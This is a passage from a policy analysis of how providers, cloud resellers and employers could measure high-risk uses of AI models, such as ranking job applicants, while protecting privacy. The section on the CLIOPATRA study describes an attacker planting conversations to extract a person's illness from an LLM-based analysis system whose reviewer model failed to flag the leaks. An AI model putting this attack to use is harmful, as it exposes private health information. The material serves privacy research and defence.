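Small differences in how the software firm buys the model can determine whether the provider or the cloud company holds the text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that, for the company's most capable models, retained data stays with Amazon if a customer uses Amazon Bedrock. If the customer instead uses Claude Platform on AWS, which also runs through Amazon, Anthropic handles the data. A law that required "the provider" to report usage might therefore apply to a company that doesn't have the records.

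The software firm sees the most usage, but its brochure already puts its product in the high-risk tier. Gaps in the usage data matter more for a general office assistant built the same way, if its maker rules out use in hiring in every document and customers rank applicants with it anyway. The model provider would then see some CVs among many emails and spreadsheets, all from one account.

Splitting a job into several requests also changes its measured share of usage. In the running example, the screening product accounts for 18,000 of the model's 23,000 monthly rankings. If the product sends twelve requests per ranking, and the provider counts each request as a conversation, rankings rise from about 0.23% of the model's activity to about 2.2%. Similarly, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, breaks work into smaller API calls, and Anthropic (2026) notes in its March report that its analysis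 labels these as distinct tasks.

### What published studies exclude

If the provider in the example published figures only for its chatbot, those figures would leave out 0.2% of the model's conversations but 78% of the rankings.

Several usage studies cover only consumer accounts. Tamkin and colleagues left out customers on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, all API customers and customers whose data Anthropic does not retain, to study use by individuals. The data that Anthropic gave outside researchers in 2026 came only from the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's appendix, and the Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. OpenAI's large study also covered only consumer accounts. A more recent Anthropic study, on research use, examined 207,049 consumer sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic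 Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

Public collections of conversations don't supply the missing data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that these collections lean towards casual use, which seems likely to include even less hiring work than ordinary consumer traffic.

These exclusions make sense for studies of how individuals use AI, but they would be a serious flaw in a measurement that set a legal tier, because organisations carry out most of the listed high-risk uses. Consumer data still includes some relevant use, because the manager of a small firm may well have an ordinary Pro account, but a bank is much less likely to assess thousands of loan applications through one.

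Anthropic's economic reports are the main exception because they have included API traffic since September 2025. The first API sample contained a million transcripts from customers who made up roughly half of Anthropic's direct API use. If the other half included more recruitment firms or lenders, the published shares would be too low for hiring and lending, which are uses a regulator cares about.

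The API samples also cover only *first-party* traffic, which customers send directly to Anthropic, so they leave out customers who reach Claude through a cloud company's own service. The January 2026 report combined API traffic with conversations on the Free, Pro and Max plans, but left out chat on the Team and Enterprise plans. If the haulage company's office staff used a Team subscription to rank drivers, their conversations would appear in neither sample.

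### How business use differs from consumer use

The two samples in that report are large enough to compare, at a million records each from the same week in November 2025.

| Kind of use | Consumer plans | First-party API |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 46% | 74% |
| *Directive*: the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 36% | 52% |
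| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Teaching and library tasks | 16% | 4% |
| Arts, design and entertainment tasks | 11% | 6% |

A regulator who estimated business use from the consumer column would underestimate office work by almost half and overestimate education fourfold. The errors could easily be larger for rare uses, since a single big customer can account for much of the API traffic in a narrow field.

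In August 2025, 1.9% of the sampled API transcripts fell into a group that Anthropic labelled as processing and evaluating "professional business and recruitment data". This is the closest Anthropic's published figures for business use come to the hiring example, but the group could include copying phone numbers from CVs into a database or checking suppliers' invoices. It shows that some businesses had connected Claude to recruitment work, but not how many let it assess applicants.

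The higher share of directive use matters for risk as well as measurement. Anthropic describes businesses supplying the context and Claude's output going directly to end users or other software. In the screening product, a score could remove an applicant from the list before anyone has read the application, whereas a manager using a chat might question the ranking.

In directive use, an API request may contain the developer's standing instructions, such as "You score candidates for recruiters", which give a classifier far better evidence of who the user is than most chat messages do. But the user usually sends no later message such as "I'll interview your top four", so it is even harder to tell whether the output affected a decision.

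The classifier's error rates are also harder to measure on business traffic. For the consumer plans, Anthropic's researchers could check labels against a small set of conversations that staff were allowed to read because users had submitted them with feedback. For the API, they used internal and artificial data. A specificity of 99% on artificial API requests might not hold for real ones.

Consumer data may also become less representative over time. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coding continued to move from Claude's chat product to the API, while personal use rose from 35% to 42% of consumer conversations. The shares of two automated API workflows, sales outreach and market trading, at least doubled. If hiring followed the same path, employers would first paste CVs into a chatbot and later buy or build a tool that ranks them automatically. CV ranking would then make up a smaller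 share of the consumer data even as it became more common and less supervised.

### Traffic that the provider doesn't keep

Some business traffic is missing because the provider left it out of a study, and some because the provider doesn't store it. Under a *zero data retention* agreement, the provider processes a request, returns the answer and keeps neither. Anthropic offers such agreements to some business customers, mainly for the API and Claude Code, though it may still keep data to meet legal duties or combat misuse.

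Usage can still be counted under zero retention. A classifier could apply the question about ranking applicants to each request as it passes through, and save only the "Yes" or "No". Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers for zero-retention customers. When developers want answers in a fixed format, they send a template, which Anthropic stores for up to 24 hours without storing the prompts or answers. A template with the fields "applicant", "score" and "reject" would be strong evidence of what the tool is for.

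But a count made this way would be hard to check. Once the text is gone, nobody can label a sample by hand, investigate a surprising result or relabel old conversations with an updated classifier. The classifier would also process one request at a time, so it could not put the twelve scores back together into a ranking.

Providers face the same limit in security. A hacker can spread an attack over many sessions that each look harmless. Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, even from customers with zero-retention agreements. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that business customers objected and that the company announced an alternative on 1 September.

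The alternative is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them. A public beta began in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the resulting case files contain no prompts or responses, and that nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can review the conversations.

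OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August, while Anthropic still required logs, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI also receives a signal when its system finds a risk, but sees only the alert's category and severity, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

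Both systems are designed to detect misuse and do not measure usage in general. Ranking applicants is legal, so it would not trigger an alert. A system that reports only alerts also leaves out total usage, which is needed to calculate the share of usage that each use accounts for.

EFS already reads many of a customer's requests together, so it could probably recognise twelve scores as one ranking. It could probably also apply a fixed yes-or-no question to a random sample of records and return the number of "Yes" answers and the sample size. Because the records still exist, the customer's own staff could label some by hand to estimate the error rates, although a company would then be checking a measurement that might increase its own obligations.

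The larger obstacles are contractual and legal. Customers accepted automated scanning for security, and many would presumably object if it also produced figures for a regulator. EFS is optional, so a measurement based on it would miss anyone who declined it. On Amazon Bedrock and on Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in that company's environment, so the law would have to require the cloud company to report too.

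The customers who wanted these protections are also the ones whose usage a regulator would most want to measure. Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 organisations in fields including finance, healthcare, law and the public sector, and consulted every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. The AI Act's high-risk list includes uses of AI in these fields, such as in credit, public benefits and the administration of justice.

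### Models that run where no provider can log them

An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. If the software firm ran such a model on its own servers, the developer would receive no requests and there would be no cloud reseller, so the first two rows of the table would be empty. The firm and the employer would still have all their records, so only measurements taken from the model's side would miss this use.

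The best data on open-weight use comes from companies that resell access to many models. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to models from different providers, studied more than 100 trillion tokens with the investment firm a16z. *State of AI* (2026), the resulting paper, reports "substantial adoption of open-weight models" and found that creative roleplay was unusually popular, alongside coding. Roleplay hardly features in Anthropic's account of its API traffic, where all arts, design and entertainment tasks together made up 6%. OpenRouter's study counts tokens and Anthropic's counts requests, but the contrast suggests that the mix of uses at one company is a poor guide to the mix at another.

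OpenRouter's *The 2025 State of AI Report* is based on metadata, which is better for finding out which models developers choose than for telling whether a CV belongs to the user or to an applicant. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines also has no reason to go through OpenRouter, so the study would miss a hospital or police force that chose an open-weight model to keep its data in-house.

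Surveys can reach such organisations, but the questions are usually too broad. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to Anthropic's September 2025 report. A haulage company that used AI only to choose drivers could honestly answer no, because hiring is not part of the transport service it sells. A survey could ask directly about ranking applicants, but the person who fills in the form may not know how the personnel department uses AI. Some respondents would also have a reason to be vague if their answers affected the company's legal duties.

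Download counts are even weaker evidence of usage. The software firm might download a model once and use it for 216,000 scoring requests a month, while a student might download it ten times and never get it to run. Röttger and colleagues rejected downloads even as a measure of how many users a model has, which is easier to find out than what those users do.

Public procurement registers list the buyer for each contract and often the purpose. An entry for "software to assess applications for housing benefit" would be more useful to a regulator than any download figure. But registers don't cover private employers' purchases or models obtained for free, and an entry may not identify the model the software runs on. Registers could therefore help regulators find high-risk systems in government, but not calculate what share of any model's use is high-risk.

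For open-weight models, a tier based on measured use would have to rely on records from the companies that build and use products based on them. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. A lighter version of that duty for general office products would cover software firms regardless of which model they used.

### What employers can learn from their own records

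An employer with a business subscription can often analyse its staff's conversations. On 28 October 2026, Anthropic made *smart reports* generally available to organisations on its Enterprise plan. An administrator picks a team and a date range, and Claude analyses a sample of the team's transcripts. Claude then groups the work into "workstreams" and gives the cost and output of each, according to Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026). Administrators can also ask their own questions about model usage and cost. Wix, a website-building company and one of the customers, says each report draws on tens of thousands of sessions.

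These reports could reveal a high-risk use far more easily than the provider's overall figures. Rankings of applicants make up 0.05% of all the chatbot's conversations, where false alarms far outnumber them, but they might make up 20% of a personnel team's transcripts. With the sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 99% used earlier, a classifier would flag 19.6% of those transcripts, which is close enough to the true share for almost any purpose. The employer also knows who the users are and whether the applicants are real, and it can ask the recruiter whether the ranking affected who got an interview.

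The main purpose of smart reports, however, is to spread the use of Claude, not to check that use against the law. They recommend recurring workflows that a team could turn into *skills*, or reusable instructions for Claude. If the haulage company's managers often ranked drivers, a report might suggest turning that task into a skill. Following that advice could strengthen the case that the company had changed the chatbot's purpose and taken on a provider's duties under Article 25. The report would at least give the company a chance to notice the problem first.

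Anthropic also states that smart reports are not for evaluating individual performance or making employment decisions. An employer could use one to learn that its personnel team ranks applicants, but should not use it to discipline a recruiter for doing so. To stop the practice, it would need to change its instructions to the whole team.

No employer's report includes conversations on personal accounts. If a manager at a haulage company uses a free chatbot on a private phone to rank drivers, the company has no record of it. The chatbot's provider has the full text but may be able to identify the account only by a private email address. Published figures on consumer use could include the conversation, probably classified as work, without linking it to any employer.

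Hidden work use of personal accounts may be common. Nearly half of the conversations on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans in November 2025 were for work, although some of those users are self-employed or have employers who pay for a Pro account. Surveys also suggest hidden use, though they don't measure it. Anthropic's September 2025 report contrasts the 40% adoption that American consumers and employees reported in 2024 with the nine in ten firms that reported not using AI, but the questions differ, and large firms employ many people yet count only once. An anonymous survey of the company's own managers would probably reveal more about hidden use than any log, if they trusted it to stay anonymous.

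## What privacy protection removes from the data, and what it fails to protect

A provider that holds the full text of a conversation will not normally show it to people who only want usage figures. It gives them summaries and counts instead. These omit some details that a regulator may need, and they can still expose a person.

### Clio's four layers

Clio, Anthropic's analysis system, protects privacy in four layers. Tamkin and colleagues assumed that none of them would be reliable alone.

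1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. The model that describes each group has the same instructions as the first.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

"Private" covers anything that could identify a person, a small community or a particular organisation, such as a business with 15 staff. The reviewing model scores text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). The lowest acceptable score is 3, for text that narrows who it could describe to a few thousand people.

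Tamkin and colleagues tested the layers on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, but only about 1.5% of the summaries did. Almost all the final group descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

This result depends on the accuracy of the model that gave the scores. On a test set of 1,237 descriptions, the model separated private from acceptable ones with 98% accuracy. But Tamkin and colleagues made the private examples by inserting invented details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into harmless descriptions. The test therefore shows that the model detects a name or an address, but it is much weaker evidence that the model detects ordinary facts that identify someone only in combination.

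### Rare uses disappear first

Suppose Clio drops any group of fewer than 50 conversations. In 2026, Anthropic used a sample of 250,000 conversations for each outside research group. A use that makes up 0.01% of conversations would appear in about 25 conversations in a sample that size, so Clio would drop it.

Ranking job applicants makes up 0.05% of the invented chatbot's conversations, or about 125. That meets the minimum if Clio puts them all in one group, but it might split them into rankings of drivers, nurses and shop staff, each with fewer than 50 conversations. If a regulator wanted separate figures for the 27 EU member states, there would be fewer than five conversations per country on average.

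Anthropic merges some groups that are too small to publish, so the rankings might also remain in the data under a broader name, mixed with other activities. The company plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies. With a minimum of 200, the rankings could not form their own group in this sample. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when that behaviour matters a great deal, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

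A larger sample would help, because the minimum is a fixed number. A sample of all 10 million of the chatbot's monthly conversations would contain 1,000 examples of a use that makes up 0.01% of them.

Suppose a provider uses a classifier to answer a fixed yes-or-no question about each of 250,000 conversations, then withholds the number of "Yes" answers because it is below 50. The regulator still learns that the measured share is under 0.02%, which may be all it needs to know if the legal threshold is 0.05%. It could not draw the same conclusion from the absence of a hiring group in Clio's results, because the hiring conversations could be scattered across other groups.

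Readers can sometimes work out a withheld number exactly from the published ones. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. The company counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation. That standard seems reasonable for a national count of conversations that rank job applicants, since knowing that 12 of 250,000 conversations did so does not identify the employers.

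These limits apply to research results, but when Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final review, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes both versions to users. The company can therefore look for a rare use in its own records even if the published figures could never show it.

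### Leaks through the summaries

The simplest leak is a summary that repeats what somebody typed. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations, then grouped and summarised them. When the summaries quoted example conversations, they leaked a planted string in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and ran a filter that removes text resembling an email address, phone number or similar identifier. This reduced the leaks to zero but also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32.

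Clio paraphrases conversations, so the figure of 50 out of 52 is weak evidence about its leak rate. The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Mehta's filter was designed to recognise strings like the planted ones. Mehta did not test the filter and the minimum size separately, so the filter alone may account for the zero. If it does, the minimum size removed 22 groups for no measured benefit. A filter of this kind would also miss a description such as "the only female driver at a haulage firm in Ghent".

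Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, studied leaks of that second kind. Their attacker wants to learn one person's illness and already knows the person's age, gender and at least one symptom. The attacker also has a list of possible illnesses and knows how the analysis system is set up, and can read its published summaries and add conversations to its data. The researchers used a local copy of Clio that they built, not Anthropic's live system, and gave it real chats from the public WildChat collection, together with invented medical chats as targets.

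| Models running the copy of Clio | Symptoms known | Chats analysed | Targets whose illness the attacker extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | One | 1,000 | about 65% |
| Claude | One | 1,000 | 17% |
| Claude | Five | 1,000 | 26% |
| Claude | Five | 10,000 | 8% |
| Claude | Five | 100,000 | 2% |

In the remaining cases the attacker made no guess. When the attacker named an illness, it was almost always correct. Guessing from age, gender and one symptom, without seeing any summaries, was right for 22% of the targets.

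The 65% comes from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models, using instructions nobody had adapted for those models. The Claude rows are closer to Anthropic's system, and in them the attack works less often as the dataset grows. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy has to hold for everyone, including unusual cases, and that a 2% success rate still leaves some people clearly exposed. But the attack revealed less about those people than the table suggests, because a guess made without the summaries would have been right for about half of them.

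Their most damaging result is that the model doing the final review flagged none of the 163 group descriptions from which the attacker extracted an illness, across the four model families they tested. More than half received the top score of 5, on the grounds that they contained no names or locations and that age and gender are common facts. Using a stronger Claude model as the reviewer did not help. The 98% accuracy that Tamkin and colleagues measured evidently does not apply to facts that identify someone only in combination.

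### The dispute over the 2026 audit

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the problem before publishing. The company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the overall risk from such attacks. It said it was exploring measures such as better filtering of sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio. The researchers doubt that these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee.

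In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of an outside privacy audit. It had given a laboratory at Imperial College London the group descriptions it was about to release, a written account of the risks it wanted to prevent, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks. The auditors could not identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. This finding prompted the plan to raise the minimum group sizes.

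In its account of the risks, Anthropic judges that an attacker could plant conversations, but that doing so would be far too difficult to be worthwhile. The attacker would not know the research question or the sampling period in advance. The planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling, be similar enough to form a group, and get past both automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit therefore did not rule out their attack. Outside researchers, and people they talk to, may know a study's design before it runs. Clio's privacy protection would then depend on how hard it is to insert large numbers of conversations, and malicious actors reportedly insert them routinely.

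Anthropic has the better argument about its own occasional studies. If a study draws 250,000 conversations from 10 million, any one person's conversation has a one in 40 chance of inclusion, and the attack seldom works on large datasets. But a measurement required by law would lose some of these defences. The law would state the question, the official calendar would give the reporting period, and the sample might include every conversation. If the provider also published written descriptions of groups, the objection would be much harder to dismiss.

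### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a published result. Suppose x and x′ are two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(x) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including someone's record can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. The δ (delta) allows for a small probability, such as one in a million, that this limit fails. The guarantee holds no matter what the attacker already knows or how many conversations the attacker adds. Clio's layers cannot provide this guarantee.

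To protect a count, a provider can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero. The noise has a scale of

b = Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that one person can change the count. About 95% of the time, the noise lies within 3b of zero.

Suppose employers rank applicants in 200 conversations on a small chatbot, and one user can add up to 50 conversations. With ε = 0.5, the noise scale is 50 / 0.5 = 100, and the noise can reach 300 in either direction. The published figure could then be anything from −100 to 500, so readers could not tell from it whether anyone used the chatbot for hiring.

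Capping each user at one conversation reduces the noise scale to 1 / 0.5 = 2, but it also lowers the count. Suppose the 200 rankings come from 20 managers who each had 50 conversations that month, ten of them rankings. If the provider keeps one random conversation per user, it will keep only about four rankings, and the noise will hide those too. The provider could instead count the users who ranked applicants at least once.

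| What the provider counts | Noise scale | Count before noise | Likely published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ranking, up to 50 per user | 100 | 200 | −100 to 500 |
| One random conversation per user | 2 | about 4 | −2 to 10 |
| Users with at least one ranking | 2 | 20 | 14 to 26 |

Counting users works best here, although it multiplies false alarms and tells the regulator how many managers ranked applicants, not how often.

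The noise stays the same size regardless of traffic. In the running example, with 5,000 rankings among 10 million conversations, even noise with a scale of 100 would produce a figure between about 4,700 and 5,300. That error is far smaller than the one from false alarms, which could raise the measured share from 0.05% to 1.05%. For a large service, differential privacy may be one of the smaller sources of error in the measurement.

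Differential privacy reduces accuracy most for small services, breakdowns by country and frequent reports, whose privacy losses add up. For someone who uses the chatbot all year, twelve monthly reports at ε = 0.5 give a total ε of 6, which means that including that person's data could change the probability of a given set of reports by a factor of up to e^6, or about 400. Keeping the yearly total at 0.5 would require a noise scale of 24 in each monthly count of users, or 4 if the provider reported only twice a year.

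### What Urania and Calliope lose

In these examples the provider already knows what it is counting. Clio's open-ended grouping is harder to protect because a group's name can reveal private information. Two systems from Google researchers try to protect this kind of grouping.

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds noise when grouping conversations and when counting the keywords in each group. A language model then describes each group using only its keywords. The researchers ran the system on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those of a simplified, unprotected version of Clio.

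| Privacy setting | Topic overlap with the unprotected version |
|---|---|
| None | 0.907 |
| Very low | 0.723 |
| Low | 0.461 |
| Medium | 0.271 |
| High | 0.078 |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to 300 at the high one. Even the high setting is not especially strict, because the epsilons of its separate steps add up to about 5.

Between the very low and low settings, the number of groups fell by 11%, but topic overlap fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy grouping systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which kinds. This would be a serious flaw in a legal measurement because the missing conversations could include rare high-risk uses.

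Language models used as judges preferred Urania's summaries to the unprotected ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because the judges compared descriptions of individual conversations, and such comparisons would not reveal that a whole topic was missing. Both kinds of summary also averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when the judges scored them separately.

Annamalai and colleagues, including Peter Kairouz, who had also worked on Urania, tried their attack on a version of that system. When the attacker named an illness at ε = 25, it was correct 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% for Clio in the same test. The formal guarantee is almost meaningless at an epsilon that high, so the noise seems to have protected people better in practice than the guarantee requires. At ε = 50, the attacker was again right 100% of the time against the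 Qwen version.

In October, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) published *CALLIOPE*, which describes a successor to Urania. Calliope drops the geometric grouping that caused much of Urania's loss. A language model picks keywords for each conversation, and the system adds noise to the number of conversations that contain each keyword. It discards keywords whose noisy counts fall below a threshold, uses the model to propose topics from the rest, and sorts the conversations into those topics.

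Under strict privacy, Calliope produces broader topics, while Urania produces a partly random grouping. In the extreme case, with no keywords left, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. Calliope's descriptions fitted their contents better than Urania's on six datasets, including bank customers' questions and film reviews. Human raters compared the two systems on three of these datasets. The two systems did about equally well on a task that involved spotting an item that did not belong in a group. Calliope costs more to run, at about $175 for the largest dataset compared with $40 for Urania.

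Broader topics are easier to read, but they don't help a regulator looking for a narrow use. The added noise may leave "recruitment" in the results but remove "ranking applicants for driving jobs." Both systems also protect each document or conversation separately, so someone who discusses an illness in 30 conversations gets much weaker protection than the stated epsilon suggests.

### Why a fixed legal list costs less privacy

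A system that looks for unknown topics must hide the existence of a rare topic, since a keyword that appears in only one conversation could point to one person. Cohen and colleagues set the threshold for this at roughly

τ = c × (1 + ln(c/δ) / ε)

where c is the number of keywords each conversation may contribute. With five keywords, ε = 0.5 and δ of one in a million, τ is about 160. A keyword would have to appear in around 160 conversations before it was likely to be published, even if the whole privacy budget went on this step.

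The categories in the AI Act's high-risk list are already public, so publishing a count for "ranking job applicants" does not reveal that the category exists. The provider therefore needs to add noise to the count but does not need to withhold counts below a threshold. If one conversation changes the count by at most one, the noise has a scale of 2, and the provider could usefully report a use that occurs 25 times. If each conversation gets only one label, the provider could also report all the listed uses with the same privacy guarantee, because adding or removing a conversation would change only one of the counts.

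Fixed labels also leave far less for an attacker to extract, because the provider publishes only numbers and no text that could mention a user's illness. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT used fixed labels and published only results that combined at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to extract open-ended information from such a system. They warn that rare combinations of labels could still identify a conversation, and that an attacker could plant chats to push a small group over the 100-user minimum. They have not tested either attack on OpenAI's system.

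A short public list of questions, answered with noisy counts a few times a year, would reveal the least private information. To find new uses of the model that the list should cover, an authority could separately run a tool like Clio or Calliope, without publishing the results in detail.

### Reusing conversations for a new purpose

Differential privacy limits what the published figures reveal but does not protect the stored conversations. Liu and colleagues point out that their method does not address the risks of collecting so much data in one place.

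Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not reuse the data in ways incompatible with them. A driver who gives a chatbot a CV to improve is not supplying it to help a regulator classify the chatbot. The twelve drivers whose applications a manager pastes in are even further removed from that purpose, since they may never have used the chatbot.

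The GDPR treats reusing personal data for statistics as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards. A law requiring providers to measure usage could also give them a legal basis for doing so, if it were proportionate to a public aim. Some conversations would need extra justification because a CV in them may reveal a disability or trade union membership, and the GDPR gives such data special protection.

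According to the GDPR's recitals, statistical results and the data behind them should not be used to support decisions about particular individuals, even under the exception for statistics. This limit seems to allow an authority to use the records to place a chatbot in a risk tier, because that is a decision about a company's product, but it would not allow the authority to use them to find the manager who ranked the drivers. The authority might be tempted to do so because the haulage company may have taken on a provider's duties under Article 25 of the AI Act.

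The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous results, but it does cover the analysis that produces them. Anthropic assesses its releases against three criteria in the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation. Nobody should be able to single out one person's record, match it to information held elsewhere, or draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. Output that lets someone infer a person's illness, as in the CLIOPATRA experiment, would fail the third criterion.

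Storage is the harder problem because auditors need the original text to check a classifier's labels, so a law might require providers to keep it for longer. If a provider that normally deleted conversations after 30 days had to keep them for a year, it would hold about twelve times as much text that a thief could steal or a court could demand. A provider could instead keep the text of a random sample for checking, and only the classifier's "Yes" or "No" for every other conversation. In the earlier illustration, a sample of 100,000 conversations, or 1% of the chatbot's monthly traffic, was enough.

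### The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs

Stored conversations can leave a company's control through a lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other news organisations joined. They asked for ChatGPT conversations to see how people use the chatbot to create outputs that the news organisations say infringe their copyright. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs.

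OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy. Wang refused to reconsider in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she held the company had not shown how users were at risk, since the logs would be de-identified and a protective order would restrict their use. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business, so the sample is around a thousandth of them or less.

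ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI offered to search the logs itself and produce only the conversations involving the plaintiffs, but the court rejected this. The offer resembles the most private way to measure use, in which the company queries its own records and hands over only the answer. A law could require a regulator to accept such an answer, but it would be harder to stop the opposing side in a lawsuit from asking for the underlying conversations.

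De-identified conversations can also still identify people. Removing names and email addresses leaves the rest of the conversation intact, and in the CLIOPATRA experiment, an age, a gender and a symptom were enough to link an illness to a person. The protective order may matter more, because it limits who can read the logs and what they can do with them, but it works only if people obey it.

In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They accuse it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A French report, *Le New York Times accuse OpenAI d'avoir menti*, says the alleged deletions covered billions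 of records, despite a court order to preserve them. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, but the case shows that a company cannot always protect its users by deleting data quickly, because a lawsuit can require it to keep the data.

At the start of November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide all or part of the case without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

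OpenAI already had the logs, so no usage-measurement law caused the order. Such a law would increase the privacy risk only if it led companies to keep more text or copy it elsewhere. Police and intelligence services have their own powers to demand records, and a regulator with an archive of conversations would be an obvious place to ask, whereas one that received only counts would have no conversations to hand over.

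### Questions people stop asking

People may also change what they type if they think someone is analyzing it. Mehta argues that published analyses could deter users from asking about mental health, domestic violence, immigration problems or misconduct at work, even if no summary names anyone. CanaryBench did not measure this effect. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find a system like Clio invasive and trust the company less.

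The size of the effect is unknown, and it probably depends on what users hear about the analysis. "The company counts how many employers rank applicants" sounds less alarming than "the government analyses your chats", though both could describe the same yes-or-no question. A short public list of questions would at least let people check what the provider is looking for.

If people do hold back, those who needed the advice lose out first. The usage data also becomes distorted, because the most worried users are the most likely to leave. When someone moves a sensitive question to a model on their own computer, that kind of use makes up a smaller share of the chatbot's measured usage, even though it is no less common overall.

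## Who gains from distorting the figures, and how outsiders can check them

Once usage figures decide a company's legal duties, some people have reasons to distort them deliberately. The figures can also change unintentionally, such as when someone stops asking a chatbot about a sensitive subject.

### What a provider can do to its own figure

Suppose the law sets a threshold at 0.5% of conversations, and employers now use the invented chatbot to rank applicants in 60,000 of its 10 million monthly conversations, or 0.6%. The provider could get below the threshold without preventing any of these rankings.

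If the provider writes the classifier's question, it could define the use narrowly and so distort the figures without lying. For example, if the question mentions only "ranking", the classifier could miss a manager's request for a separate score for each driver.

It could also move customers to a channel that the law doesn't measure. If the law covers only the chatbot, persuading a few recruitment agencies to switch to a zero-retention API might be enough, because moving about 10,050 rankings off the chatbot would bring the share below 0.5%. Or it could dilute the share to the same level by adding just over 2 million conversations about recipes, perhaps through a free assistant in a supermarket's app. Dilution doesn't work against a threshold set as an absolute number of rankings.

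The easiest option for a provider is not to measure usage at all. If a rule attaches duties to what a provider knows, running the analysis can create new duties, so a company's lawyers might reasonably advise against it. An authority can check a false figure against the records, but it has no figure to check if the provider never measured.

OpenAI and Anthropic examine their usage data and publish some of what they find. But they began publishing when no legal risk tier depended on the results, so this is weak evidence of how they would behave if one did.

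### Employers who describe their use vaguely

An employer that ranks applicants with a general chatbot may take on a provider's duties, so it gains from hiding this use. The haulage company's manager could ask the chatbot to "compare these profiles" and leave out the job advert. A software firm could change its standing instructions from "You score candidates for recruiters" to "You compare documents against criteria".

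If instructions are vague, a model with no information about the job may favour the wrong drivers. People also seem to give more detail when more is at stake. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude rate how precisely people worded their requests, and the average rating was 1.21 times as high for high-stakes tasks as for trivial ones. However, none of those people risked taking on a legal duty by being precise.

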